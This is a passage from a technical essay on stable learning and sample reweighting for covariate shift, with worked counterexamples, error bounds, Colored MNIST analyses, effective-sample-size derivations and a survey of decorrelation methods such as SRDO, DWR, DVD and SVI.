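$$\mathbb{E}_w[X_1Y]=\mathbb{E}_w[X_1^2]\;\mathbb{E}_w[X_2]=0,$$

and the same calculation gives zero for $X_2$. Both coefficients are zero under every set of weights of this kind. Theorem 5.2 is therefore false for this outcome if valid weights must give the features a mean of zero.

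The appendix proof doesn't impose that requirement. It begins by choosing independent distributions for the other features so that the average outcome still depends on $X_i$. It then chooses a distribution for $X_i$ that makes this average correlated with $X_i$. For the product, the average outcome at a given $X_1$ is $X_1\,\mathbb{E}_w[X_2]$, which depends on $X_1$ only if the mean of $X_2$ is not zero. In a regression with an intercept, the coefficients are

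$$\beta_w(X_1)=\mathbb{E}_w[X_2],\qquad \beta_w(X_2)=\mathbb{E}_w[X_1].$$

Both theorems hold if the regression has an intercept and the weights only have to make the features independent. Without an intercept, Theorem 5.1 holds only if the means are zero, but Theorem 5.2 fails when they are.

The table shows weights that work when each feature is +1 or −1 and all four combinations are equally common.

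| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $Y$ | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2.25 | 56.25% |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.75 | 18.75% |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.75 | 18.75% |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.25 | 6.25% |

The features are still independent, but each now has a mean of 0.5, so each gets a coefficient of 0.5. With equal weights, which also make the features independent, both coefficients are zero.

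Nothing in the algorithms favours the first set of weights over the second. The weights in the proof depend on the true relation, which an analyst does not know. SRDO preserves each feature's training distribution, so when both features average zero in training, SRDO misses both, however large the sample. DWR also favours equal weights here, because it penalises uneven ones.

Reweighting can more easily produce a nonzero coefficient for other nonlinear outcomes. If $Y=X^2$ and $X$ is symmetric around zero, the coefficient is zero, but weights that skew the distribution of $X$ can make the coefficient nonzero while keeping the mean at zero. For the product, only weights that change the means can do this.

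Exact cancellation may well be rare, as Xu and colleagues say, but a small coefficient can be as easy to overlook in a finite sample as a zero one. In the table's example, a model that drops both features can only predict a constant, so its mean squared error with equal weights is 1, whereas a flexible model with both features makes no errors. Adding $X_1X_2$ as an input to the regression would solve the problem, but the analyst has to suspect the interaction or try every pair.

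### Finite samples and imperfect weights

In practice, an analyst has $n$ examples and estimated weights $\hat w$. Theorem 5.3 bounds the distance between the resulting coefficients $\hat\beta$ and the coefficients $\beta_w$ that the ideal weights $w$ would give with unlimited data. It requires bounded features, noise without heavy tails and weights that do not leave the features nearly collinear. The bound uses these quantities:

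- $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise in the outcome.
- $C$ is the largest gap between the expected outcome and the linear model $\beta_w\cdot X$.
- $B$ is the greatest length of a feature vector, and $p$ is the number of features.
- $w_{\max}$ is the largest estimated weight.
- $\eta$ is the typical error in the weights, with $\eta^2=\mathbb{E}[(w(X)-\hat w(X))^2]$.
- $\kappa=\Lambda-\eta\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|X\|^4}$, where $\Lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}_w[XX^\top]$. It has to be positive.

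For a large enough sample, with probability at least $1-3e^{-t}$,

$$\|\hat\beta-\beta_w\|_2^2\le\frac{4w_{\max}\sigma^2\,(p+2\sqrt{tp}+2t)}{n\kappa}+\frac{8w_{\max}B^2C^2(1+\eta)(1+\sqrt{8t})^2}{n\kappa^2}+\frac{4\eta^2M}{\kappa^2}+o(1/n).$$

Here $M$ depends on the data and the ideal weights but not on $n$, and $o(1/n)$ stands for terms that shrink faster than $1/n$.

The $\sigma^2$ term comes from noise. As in ordinary regression, it grows with the number of features and shrinks as the sample size increases. A large maximum weight also increases it, because a few noisy examples can then dominate the fit.

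The term with $C^2$ comes from misspecification and would remain even if the outcome had no noise. Under the ideal weights, the part of the outcome that a linear model cannot express is uncorrelated with the features on average, but in any one sample some correlation remains by chance, and the regression fits it. This error also shrinks as $1/n$.

The term with $\eta^2M$ comes from errors in the weights. It does not contain $n$, so more data will shrink it only if they make the weights more accurate. Clipping the weights at a lower maximum reduces the errors from noise and misspecification, but it can prevent $\hat w$ from converging to $w$.

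Xu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two algorithms to $\eta$, which can stay large for DWR. In the three-valued example, DWR's equal weights have an $\eta^2$ of about 1.78 when measured against SRDO's ideal weights. The theorem requires $\eta^2$ to be below 0.1, so the bound does not apply. For methods that estimate a density ratio, Xu and colleagues suggest a loss function that minimises $\eta^2$ directly.

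When the target weights make the features independent, the bound limits both the size of the coefficients that should be zero and the errors in the others. It does not guarantee that any coefficient will be exactly zero in a finite sample, so the analyst still needs a cutoff. In *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, some of the same researchers also aim to find the minimal stable variable set, but they acknowledge that weights good enough to eliminate the unstable features are hard to find with finite samples.

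### A test on simulated data

Xu and colleagues tested feature selection on simulated data with five stable and five unstable features. The stable features were weakly correlated with their neighbours, and all values were limited to between −2 and 2. The outcome was a linear function of the stable features, with coefficients of 1/3, −2/3, 1, −1/3 and 2/3, plus noise and a nonlinear term in the first three. The nonlinear term was $S_1S_2S_3/4$ in one version and the output of a small neural network with random weights in the other.

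They created the spurious correlation with the same kind of biased selection as in DWR's original simulation, here favouring examples in which two of the unstable features, $V_4$ and $V_5$, were close to $f(S)$, the outcome without its noise. But the selection was much stricter. At a bias rate of 2.5, an example in which both features differed from $f(S)$ by 0.1 had only a 16% chance of being kept.

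Each method learned from 10,000 examples and chose five features. Xu and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict the outcome from those five features and tested it in ten environments, half of them with the spurious correlation reversed. The competing methods included ordinary least squares, Lasso, random forests, gradient boosting and selection by correlation or mutual information.

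SRDO and DWR identified the stable features most accurately, and networks trained on the features they selected had the lowest average error and varied least between environments. All the methods did worse as the training bias grew. With the random-network outcome, SRDO outperformed DWR under strong bias, where DWR failed to find the right features. The theory did not guarantee that DWR would succeed when the outcome involved the product of three features, because zero covariance is not enough for such an outcome.

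In a separate test, Xu and colleagues ranked the features by the size of SRDO's coefficients and trained networks on different numbers of top-ranked features. In all eight rankings they list, covering two outcomes and four bias rates, the five stable features ranked above the five unstable ones. The networks predicted best under covariate shift when given only those five. A perfectly flexible network with unlimited data would have done equally well with all ten, so the result reflects the practical benefit of removing unnecessary features when flexibility and data are limited.

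This success goes well beyond what Theorem 5.3 can guarantee. For the product outcome, $C=2$ and $B^2=40$. If the largest weight is 10, $\kappa=0.5$ and the weights are otherwise perfect, the theorem requires about 35,000 examples for 98% confidence. Even if we ignore that requirement, the misspecification term at 10,000 examples is about 275, while the squares of the true linear coefficients sum to only 2.1. The theorem shows how the error shrinks with more data, but it does not explain why 10,000 examples were enough.

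The experiment was also easier than a real selection problem in some ways. Every method was told to choose five features, only two of the five unstable features were misleading (the other three were pure noise), and every stable feature had a linear effect. For the product outcome, SRDO always ranked the stable features by their linear coefficients, from $S_3$ down to $S_1$ and $S_4$. The theory predicts this order when the weights make the features nearly independent with mean zero. Under such weights, the product $S_1S_2S_3$ adds nothing to any coefficient, so a feature that affected the outcome only through this product would probably have ranked among the unstable ones.

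## Spurious features that decorrelation cannot remove

The guarantees so far assume that the expected outcome does not depend on an unstable feature once the stable features are known. A feature can violate this assumption and still be spurious in the ordinary sense that its relation to the outcome changes between environments. Weights that depend only on the features do not remove such a feature, no matter how much data there is.

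### Features that result from the outcome

Colored MNIST is one such case. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. The final label determined each digit's colour, except for errors in 20% of the images in one training environment, 10% in another and 90% in the test environment.

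In the training environment with 10% errors, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 90% of the time, independently given the label. We assume that the two labels are equally common, and that each feature equals 1 when it indicates label 1 and 0 otherwise. By Bayes' theorem, shape multiplies the odds of label 1 by 3 when it equals 1 and by 1/3 when it equals 0. For colour, the factors are 9 and 1/9.

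| Shape | Colour | Share of images | Weight for independence | Chance of label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 35% | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 15% | 1.67 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 15% | 1.67 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 35% | 0.71 | 0.96 |

The last column is exactly additive:

$$P(Y=1\mid\text{shape},\text{colour})=\tfrac{1}{28}+\tfrac{6}{28}\,\text{shape}+\tfrac{20}{28}\,\text{colour}.$$

Shape adds 0.21 to the probability of label 1, and colour adds 0.71. A linear regression fits this relation exactly, and reweighting does not change the relation, so the weighted and unweighted regressions have the same coefficients. Both classifiers' predictions therefore match colour. They are right 90% of the time in this environment and 10% of the time in the test environment, whereas a classifier that used only shape would be right 75% of the time in both.

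Reweighting also makes shape a weaker predictor. In the weighted data, shape alone predicts 61% of labels correctly, down from 75%, while colour alone still predicts 86%, down from 90%. Both features belong to the minimal stable variable set here, so a perfect feature-selection method would keep colour.

Arjovsky and colleagues give a similar example for regression. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the outcome $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and an effect $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The expected outcome given both features is

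$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_1,X_2]=\frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}X_1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}X_2.$$

With $\sigma^2=10$, the effect $X_2$ gets a coefficient of 0.91 and the cause gets 0.09. This relation is also linear, so reweighting does not change it. If a new environment changes how $X_2$ arises, the predictions can be wrong by any amount. *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2020) includes separate simulations of the two situations, one with selection bias and one in which the unstable features are a multiple of the outcome plus noise.

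The damage depends on how much uncertainty the stable features leave. If shape matched the label 99% of the time instead of 75%, colour would add only 0.08 to the chance of label 1, and if shape always matched, colour would add nothing. This helps explain why balancing still improved predictions in the 2018 simulation that selected examples by their outcome. Kuang and colleagues point out that the stable features were an important factor in the outcome, so controlling for them weakened the link that selection had created.

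Weights that also depend on the label can completely remove a model's reliance on colour. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) describes balancing the data so that the label is independent of a known spurious feature. For example, "Titanic" should then occur equally often in positive and negative film reviews. For the digits, this means a weight of 0.56 for images whose colour matches the label and 5 for the rest. The chance of label 1 then depends only on shape, and is either 0.75 or 0.25. But the analyst has to know that colour is the spurious feature, because balancing shape in the same way would leave a model that relies on colour alone.

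### Stable causes missing from the data

Kuang and colleagues assume in their 2020 paper that all stable features are observed. A made-up version of the hospital example shows what happens when one is missing. Suppose 90% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients survive, but the records list only age and income. At the city hospital, 80% of high-income patients and 20% of low-income patients receive the treatment, regardless of age. Survival is then 82% in the high-income group and 58% in the low-income group.

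Weights can make age and income independent, but the 24-point gap in survival between income groups remains because it exists among patients of the same age. At another hospital, which treats half of each income group, 70% of both groups survive. A model trained at the city hospital overestimates survival at this second hospital by 12 percentage points for patients with high incomes and underestimates it by 12 points for the others. Reweighting could have removed the influence of income only if the records had shown which patients were treated.

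A hidden variable can also affect both the features and the outcome. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) shows that a shift in such a confounder's distribution can change the features, the outcome and the relation between them at once. In the paper's simulation, the outcome rises with the one observed feature within every environment, but a regression on the combined data gives a negative slope, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Stable learning would not correct the slope, since there is no second feature to decorrelate from the first. Invariant risk minimization, which looks for a representation whose best predictor is the same in every training environment, did not solve the problem.

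Adding a feature that carried information about the hidden confounder improved predictions in new environments, so removing every such feature would be a mistake. But data from a single training environment gives no direct evidence of which of these features will remain reliable.

### Combinations that never occur

Reweighting also fails when the data lack some combination of features. Suppose that of 100 photographs, 50 show dogs in water, 10 show cats in water, and 40 show cats on land. For animal and background to be independent, the weighted share of photographs showing dogs on land must equal the share showing dogs times the share taken on land. No photographs show dogs on land, so their share is zero under any weights, and exact independence requires discarding all the dogs or all the photographs on land.

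SRDO would only partly reduce the correlation between "dog" and "water", from 0.82 to 0.45 with an ideal classifier. Its artificial table would have about 20 dogs on land in every 100 rows, but no real photograph shows a dog on land, so every animal on land in the weighted data is still a cat. Weights proportional to $1/P(x)$ would leave all the dogs and half the cats in water, an imbalance of 0.5, which agrees with the formula that Kuang and colleagues derive for one missing combination out of four.

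If all the dogs were photographed in water and all the cats on land, the dog and water features would be identical across the training samples, and no weights could separate them. A model that recognised water would fit these photographs as well as one that recognised dogs.

Xu and colleagues defend the assumption that every combination of feature values has a positive probability by arguing that data always contain some uncertainty. This is reasonable for the population, but an analyst has only a sample. If one photograph in a million shows a dog on land, the assumption holds, yet a collection of 10,000 photographs will almost certainly contain none. The analyst then has to collect more photographs or restrict the model to the combinations in the data.

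### What replaces environment labels

Arjovsky and colleagues argue that shuffling data from different sources together discards information about which relations are stable. In Colored MNIST, an image with shape 1 and colour 0 has label 1 in 43% of cases in the training environment with 20% colour errors, but in 25% of cases in the environment with 10%. Keeping the two environments apart makes it possible to see that the labels depend on the images differently in each.

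Combining the two environments hides this difference. When they are mixed equally, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes another process that produces exactly the same combined data. In that process, colour determines the label with a 15% error rate, so colour is the stable feature. Shape is an effect of the label and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. The paper also proves the general result that combined data cannot identify which features are invariant without further assumptions or information.

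They also tested existing methods on digits generated by each process. Environment Inference for Invariant Learning, which infers the environments from the errors of an ordinary model, had 67% test accuracy when shape was stable but 18% when colour was. Invariant risk minimization, which used the true environment labels, reached 66% and 85% respectively.

Stable learning avoids the ambiguity by assuming covariate shift. If $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same in every environment and the training data cover every combination of features in the test data, a single training distribution is enough to determine which features are unnecessary, without observing a correlation change. Recording all the stable features makes the assumption about $P(Y\mid X)$ more plausible, but it doesn't help if the outcome affects a recorded feature differently in different environments.

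A weighted regression on the combined digits gives shape a coefficient of 0.29 and colour a coefficient of 0.60, whichever process produced the digits. It therefore relies mainly on colour, which works for the process in which colour is stable and fails badly for the other. Both processes violate the covariate shift assumption, because $P(Y\mid X)$ differs between environments in each.

### Selection on features

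The best defence of stable learning is that many spurious correlations arise because someone collected the data selectively. If the chance of selecting an example depends only on its features, then

$$P(Y\mid X,\text{selected})=P(Y\mid X).$$

Such selection can make features strongly correlated without changing how the outcome depends on them, as in the 2020 simulation by Kuang and colleagues. Their example is schools and hospitals whose populations differ in demographics and in how those demographics are correlated.

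Photographs often fit this description too. Arjovsky and colleagues open with the example of a classifier that associates cows with green pastures, and they attribute the association to selection bias. People label such photographs by looking at the animal, so the label is close to a function of the image. Choosing photographs by label is then nearly the same as choosing them by their features, and the background adds almost no information about the label once the model recognises the animal.

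Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) similarly say in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* that human-labelled images may contain no features caused by the label. They built four versions of Colored MNIST, in which the link between colour and label comes from selection bias, a confounder, the label itself, or both a confounder and the label. With selection bias, ordinary training and invariant risk minimization performed about equally well. In the other three versions, ordinary training did poorly regardless of the amount of data, and invariant risk minimization did much better. Environment labels therefore matter most in the cases that stable learning excludes.

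The defence is weaker for tabular data. Xu and colleagues call covariate shift the most common kind of distribution shift, but in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ were the most common kind in five tabular datasets. Peng Cui co-wrote both papers. Reddy and colleagues also found that hidden confounding is common in tabular benchmarks. These results are a reason to check the covariate-shift assumption before using stable learning on hospital records or census data, which several of its early experiments suggest as applications.

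### Judging which case applies

An analyst can first find out how each feature and label was produced. If an annotator assigned the label after looking at the input, the features are unlikely to be effects of the label. But in a medical record, a prescription or follow-up test may result from the diagnosis, and the analyst can remove it by hand if the model must predict earlier. A specialist may also know of important causes that the records omit.

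Data collection can also select on the outcome, as when a study recruits equal numbers of people with and without a disease, or a dataset takes most of its positive cases from one hospital and most of its negative cases from another. Ahuja and colleagues cite research in which models trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied on the source of the images instead of signs of disease in the lungs.

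Missing combinations are easier to detect. With a few yes-or-no features, an analyst can count them. With more features, the analyst can use SRDO's classifier as a rough check. If it identifies some artificial rows with near certainty, the real data probably have few or no examples like them.

An analyst with labelled data from at least two sources can test the covariate shift assumption directly. The analyst trains a flexible model on the features, then trains it again with the source as an additional input. If knowing the source clearly improves predictions on held-out data, $P(Y\mid X)$ probably differs between the sources. In Colored MNIST, for some images, the predicted chance of label 1 would be 43% in one source and 25% in the other. Finding no improvement is less informative, because two hospitals may share a practice that a third does not follow.

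When nobody recorded the sources of the data, dates or locations can sometimes be used instead. Lin and colleagues propose a method that uses such information to divide the data into environments between which the spurious relations change. They trained it on houses built up to 1950, using the year of construction to form the environments, and tested it on newer houses. Its mean squared error was 0.33, compared with 0.48 for ordinary training. The method requires that the variable used to divide the data add no information about the outcome beyond what the invariant features provide, and judging whether that is true again requires knowledge of how the data arose.

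## How reweighting shrinks the effective sample size

Even when covariate shift is the only kind of shift and the data contain every combination of features, reweighting makes the estimates vary more from one sample to another, because a few examples with large weights can dominate the fit. The effective sample size expresses this loss of precision as a number of examples.

### Deriving the effective sample size

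Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, starts from the variance of a weighted average. If the outcomes $Y_i$ are independent with variance $\sigma^2$ and the weights are fixed, then

$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_iY_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right)=\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

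The weighted average has the same variance as a plain average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ outcomes. When the weights average 1, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is $n$ divided by the mean of the squared weights, and that mean equals 1 plus the variance of the weights. Equal weights give $n_{\text{eff}}=n$, and putting all the weight on one example gives $n_{\text{eff}}=1$.

In the three-valued example, SRDO's ideal weights are 0.56 for the 90% of rows where $V$ correctly indicates whether $S$ is nonzero, and 5 for the other 10%. The mean squared weight is

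$$0.9\times0.56^2+0.1\times5^2=2.78,$$

so 1,000 examples are worth 360. The rare rows contribute 2.5 of the 2.78. Much worse losses are possible. In one of Owen's simulations, 10,000 samples had an effective size of about 4.9 because a single sample had 43% of the weight.

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) warns against relying too much on this formula. Its value always lies between 1 and $n$, so it cannot show that the true variance is infinite. It depends only on the weights, although the same weights may work well for estimating one quantity and very badly for another. It also doesn't measure whether the sample is diverse. For example, a collection of photographs with no dogs on land has the largest possible effective sample size if all its weights are equal.

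### The trade between bias and variance

The same quantity appears in the error bound by Shen and colleagues. For a linear model whose misspecification never exceeds $\delta$, they give the total error of the weighted coefficients as

$$\|\hat\beta-\bar\beta\|_2=O\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\tilde\gamma}\right)+O\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[w(x)^2]}{n}}\right),$$

where $\tilde\gamma^2$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix after weighting. The square root equals $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$. (The variance formula they start from supports $\tilde\gamma^2$ rather than $\tilde\gamma$ under the noise term, but the two agree in the case they aim for, $\tilde\gamma=1$.)

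The $\delta$ term is the bias from misspecification. Reweighting reduces it by raising $\tilde\gamma$, but collecting more data does not. The $\sigma$ term is the error from noise, which grows with the square root of the mean squared weight and shrinks as the sample grows. In the three-valued example, this root is 1.67, so the noise error is about two thirds larger than with equal weights, and offsetting the increase takes 2.78 times as many examples. In a small sample, the extra noise error can outweigh the reduction in bias.

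### Two correlated normal features

For normally distributed features, the loss has an exact formula. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be standard normal with correlation $r$, and let the target distribution keep their marginals (their separate distributions) but make them independent. The variables

$$U=\frac{X_1+X_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad D=\frac{X_1-X_2}{\sqrt2}$$

are independent of each other in both distributions. Their variances are $1+r$ and $1-r$ in the training data and 1 in the target. The weight is therefore a weight for $U$ times a weight for $D$, and the mean squares multiply too.

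For one normal variable with training variance $s^2$ and target variance 1, the weight is

$$w(x)=s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2}+\frac{x^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

Multiplying the training density by $w$ gives the target density, so the mean of $w^2$ over the training data equals the mean of $w$ over the target:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{tr}}[w^2]=\frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int \exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2}\Big(2-\frac{1}{s^2}\Big)\right)dx=\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{2s^2-1}}.$$

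The integral is finite only if $s^2>1/2$, a threshold that also appears in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo methods*. Substituting $1+r$ and $1-r$ for $s^2$ and multiplying gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{tr}}[w^2]=\frac{1+r}{\sqrt{1+2r}}\cdot\frac{1-r}{\sqrt{1-2r}}=\frac{1-r^2}{\sqrt{1-4r^2}}.$$

Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are standard normal features with correlation $r > 0$, and we reweight the training data towards a target distribution in which they are independent. If the weights average 1, the effective sample size is roughly the number of examples divided by the mean squared weight, which is $(1-r^2)/\sqrt{1-4r^2}$ for $r < 0.5$. At $r=0.4$ the mean squared weight is 1.4, so the effective sample size is 71% of the actual one. From $r=0.5$ upwards the mean squared weight is infinite, because large differences between $X_1$ and $X_2$ are much more common in the target than in the training data,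 and the few training examples that have them get enormous weights.

SRDO's simulation used pairs of normal features with correlations of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The exact weights have infinite variance at all four values, so the classifier could only approximate them. The proof by Shen and colleagues that suitable weights exist avoids this problem by assuming that the density ratio is bounded, but it is unbounded for these features.

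Infinite variance does not make weighted averages useless, but it can make them converge very slowly. Owen cites a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of samples needed is roughly $e^{K}$, where $K$ is the average of $\ln w$ under the target distribution. For one pair of features,

$$K=\frac{r^2}{1-r^2}+\tfrac12\ln(1-r^2).$$

For the five pairs in the simulation, $e^K$ is about 560 at $r=0.8$ and about 28 million at $r=0.9$. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but the simulation had at most 10,000 examples at $r=0.9$.

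The effective sample size can also understate how much precision the regression coefficients lose. At $r=0.4$, the formula gives an effective sample size of 714 for 1,000 examples. But if the outcome is linear in the features with constant noise, the weighted regression estimates each coefficient only as precisely as ordinary least squares would from 450 examples. The most heavily weighted examples have large differences between the features, and these examples also have the most influence on the separate coefficients.

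### Narrower target distributions

Independence leaves the marginals free. If the target consists of independent normal features with variance $\tau^2$ instead of 1, the mean squared weight is

$$\frac{1-r^2}{\tau^2\sqrt{\big(2(1+r)-\tau^2\big)\big(2(1-r)-\tau^2\big)}},$$

for positive $r$ and $\tau^2<2(1-r)$. A narrow enough target therefore makes the variance finite for any correlation below 1. The loss is smallest at $\tau^2=\big(3-\sqrt{1+8r^2}\big)/2$. The table compares this choice with keeping the original marginals.

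| Correlation | Original marginals: one pair | Original marginals: five pairs | Best $\tau$ | Best $\tau$: one pair | Best $\tau$: five pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95% of data left | 79% | 0.96 | 96% | 82% |
| 0.4 | 71% | 19% | 0.86 | 86% | 46% |
| 0.45 | 55% | 5% | 0.83 | 82% | 38% |
| 0.6 | Infinite variance | Infinite variance | 0.72 | 70% | 17% |
| 0.8 | Infinite variance | Infinite variance | 0.51 | 49% | 3% |

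At $r=0.8$, the narrower target keeps the effective sample size at half the data for one pair, but it makes the features vary only about half as much, so they are less informative about slopes. In the bound, $\tilde\gamma$ rises only from 0.45 without weights to 0.51, so the guaranteed reduction in bias is small. With unlimited data, the weights would still remove the coefficient of an unstable feature, because that depends on independence and not on $\tilde\gamma$. But the model would then learn mostly from examples near the centre of the data, and a straight line fitted there may predict poorly further out.

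SRDO always keeps the original marginals. DWR can change them, and its penalty on the squared weights favours target distributions that need less uneven weights.

### How the loss grows with more features

When groups of features are independent of each other, each sample's weight is the product of its weights for the groups, and the mean squared weight is the product of the groups' mean squared weights. With five independent pairs of features, each pair correlated at 0.4, the mean squared weight is $1.4^5=5.4$, so the effective sample size is 19% of the actual sample size. With fifteen pairs, it would be less than 1%.

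The loss depends on more than the number of features, because a feature that is already independent of the others contributes a factor of 1. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, similarly argue that statements about the curse of dimensionality are meaningless until someone defines the dimension. They treat the mean squared weight as the key measure of how much computation is needed. In the Bayesian problems they study, it depends on an "intrinsic dimension" that reflects how informative the data are relative to prior knowledge. According to *Importance sampling for Bayesian inference* (2026), the computation needed can grow exponentially with this dimension.

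Removing only the covariances, as DWR aims to do, shrinks the effective sample size less than making the features independent. For one pair of normal features with correlation $r$, weights that make the covariance zero must have a mean square of at least $1+r^2/(1+r^2)$. Each further separate pair with the same correlation adds $r^2/(1+r^2)$ to this limit instead of multiplying it. At $r=0.4$, decorrelation could leave an effective sample size of up to 88% of the original for one pair and up to 59% for five, compared with 71% and 19% for independence with the original marginals. When correlations are strong, DWR loses more data than this limit requires, because the limit allows negative weights and DWR does not.

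Much of this loss can be unnecessary, because DWR and SRDO also remove the harmless and often strong correlations among stable features. For example, a patient's height, weight and waist measurement may all matter for a disease and rise together in every hospital. Making them independent gives most weight to patients with unusual proportions and does nothing to remove an unstable feature. *Stable Learning via Differentiated Variable Decorrelation* (2020) criticises this "aggressive decorrelation" for reducing the sample size too much and inflating the variance.

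The simulations in *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* started from five stable features with pairwise correlations of 0.9. Reweighting to make just these five independent would reduce the effective sample size to about 21% of the actual one, even with the best choice of normal target distribution. In the experiments, DWR's effective sample size fell to as little as a tenth of the actual one when there were few examples. With 1,000 examples, DWR had an Average_Error of 0.586, compared with 0.435 for least squares. With 2,000, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.421 and 0.428. The next section describes methods that leave harmless correlations alone or average several sets of weights.

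### Clipping and variance penalties

Clipping and variance penalties both limit how uneven the weights can be. Clipping lowers every weight above a maximum to that maximum. If the weights average 1 and none exceeds $c$, their mean square is at most $c$, so the effective sample size is at least $n/c$. A variance penalty adds a multiple of the mean squared weight to the loss, as DWR does with its $\lambda_3$ term. Kuang and colleagues also write this term as a hard limit, $\frac1n\sum_iw_i^2<\lambda_3$, which keeps the effective sample size above $n/\lambda_3$ when the weights average 1.

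Both remedies bring back some of the spurious correlation. Clipping reduces the weights of the examples that best separate the features, such as the rare rows where $V$ does not match $S^2$. The table shows the result in the three-valued example, with noise of standard deviation 3 added to the outcome. The correct coefficient on $V$ is zero. The last two columns give the expected squared error of the estimated coefficient, using a large-sample approximation that treats the weights as known.

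| Largest weight before rescaling | Coefficient on $V$ with unlimited data | Effective size of 1,000 examples | Squared error, 100 examples | Squared error, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (no clipping) | 0 | 360 | 0.26 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 431 | 0.22 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 543 | 0.19 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 723 | 0.18 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 953 | 0.21 | 0.121 |
| All weights equal | 0.40 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.169 |

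With 100 examples, the full weights are no better than equal weights, and a maximum weight of about 2 works best. With 1,000 examples, noise matters less, and the best maximum is a little above 4. An analyst with real data cannot make this calculation, because it requires knowing how strongly $V$ stands in for the omitted term.

A variance penalty gives the same combinations of bias and effective sample size here if the decorrelation loss includes $S^2$ and the averages of $S$, $S^2$ and $V$ stay at their training values. Setting $\lambda_3$ to 1 reduces the coefficient on $V$ only from 0.40 to 0.34. Setting it to 0.1 reduces the coefficient to 0.14, and setting it to 0.01 reduces it to 0.02.

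Theory supports limiting the weights under certain conditions. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025) note that density ratios have a finite range for discrete distributions but are likely to be unbounded for continuous ones. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, give learning guarantees for unbounded weights whose mean square is finite. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Covariate and Target Shifts* (2022), by Ma and colleagues, proves that under the same condition, clipped weights are close to optimal for kernel ridge regression, a flexible form of penalised regression. Normally distributed features correlated at 0.5 or more do not meet this condition if the independent target distribution keeps their marginals.

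An analyst who can collect more data can limit the weights without bringing back bias. Owen describes defensive mixtures, which draw a share $\alpha$ of the sample from the target distribution, so no weight exceeds $1/\alpha$. If the animal and the background were chosen independently in a tenth of the photographs, for example, no photograph would need a weight above 10, however rare dogs on land were in the rest.

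## Methods that decorrelate less or average the weights

When DWR and SRDO remove harmless correlations among stable features, the loss of precision can outweigh the benefit of reweighting. Researchers have tried to avoid this loss by leaving some correlations in place, by averaging several sets of weights, and by no longer searching for one ideal set.

### Decorrelating between groups of features

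*Stable Learning via Differentiated Variable Decorrelation* (2020) introduced Differentiated Variable Decorrelation (DVD), which groups features by how stable their correlations are, then learns weights that remove correlations only between features in different groups. Ten features form 45 pairs, but if they fall into two groups of five, DVD needs to decorrelate only 25. If one group contains the stable features, DVD keeps their correlations with each other and loses no precision by removing them.

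To form the groups, DVD needs feature data from several environments and a record of which environment each example came from. It doesn't need the outcomes for this step. A developer with full records from one hospital could use patient characteristics from several others, even if those hospitals never shared whether the patients survived. Height, weight and waist measurement would probably rise together at every hospital and end up in one group. Income and treatment would end up in different groups if their correlation varied from one hospital to another.

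If DVD puts two stable features in different groups, it decorrelates them unnecessarily and loses some precision. A worse error occurs when an unstable feature has the same correlation with a stable one in all the available environments. DVD would then group the two together and leave in place a correlation that could change in other environments.

Researchers have adapted the idea to graph neural networks. L2R-GNN forms its groups in the same way, according to *A Survey of Out-of-distribution Generalization for Graph Machine Learning* (2024). *Debiased Graph Neural Networks with Agnostic Label Selection Bias* (2022) instead uses regression coefficients to decide how much each variable counts in the decorrelation.

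### Sparse Variable Independence

Sparse Variable Independence (SVI) needs only one dataset and no environment labels. It alternates between learning weights and selecting features, and uses each round's selection to decide which correlations to spare in the next. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* gives the algorithm:

1. Learn sample weights with DWR, treating all pairs of features alike.
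2. Fit a model to the weighted data with a penalty on the number of features it uses. The fit gives each feature $i$ a score $\mu_i$ between 0 and 1, which SVI treats as the probability that the feature is stable.
3. Average the scores over recent rounds and use them to compute a mask, $A_{ij}=1-\mu_i\mu_j$.
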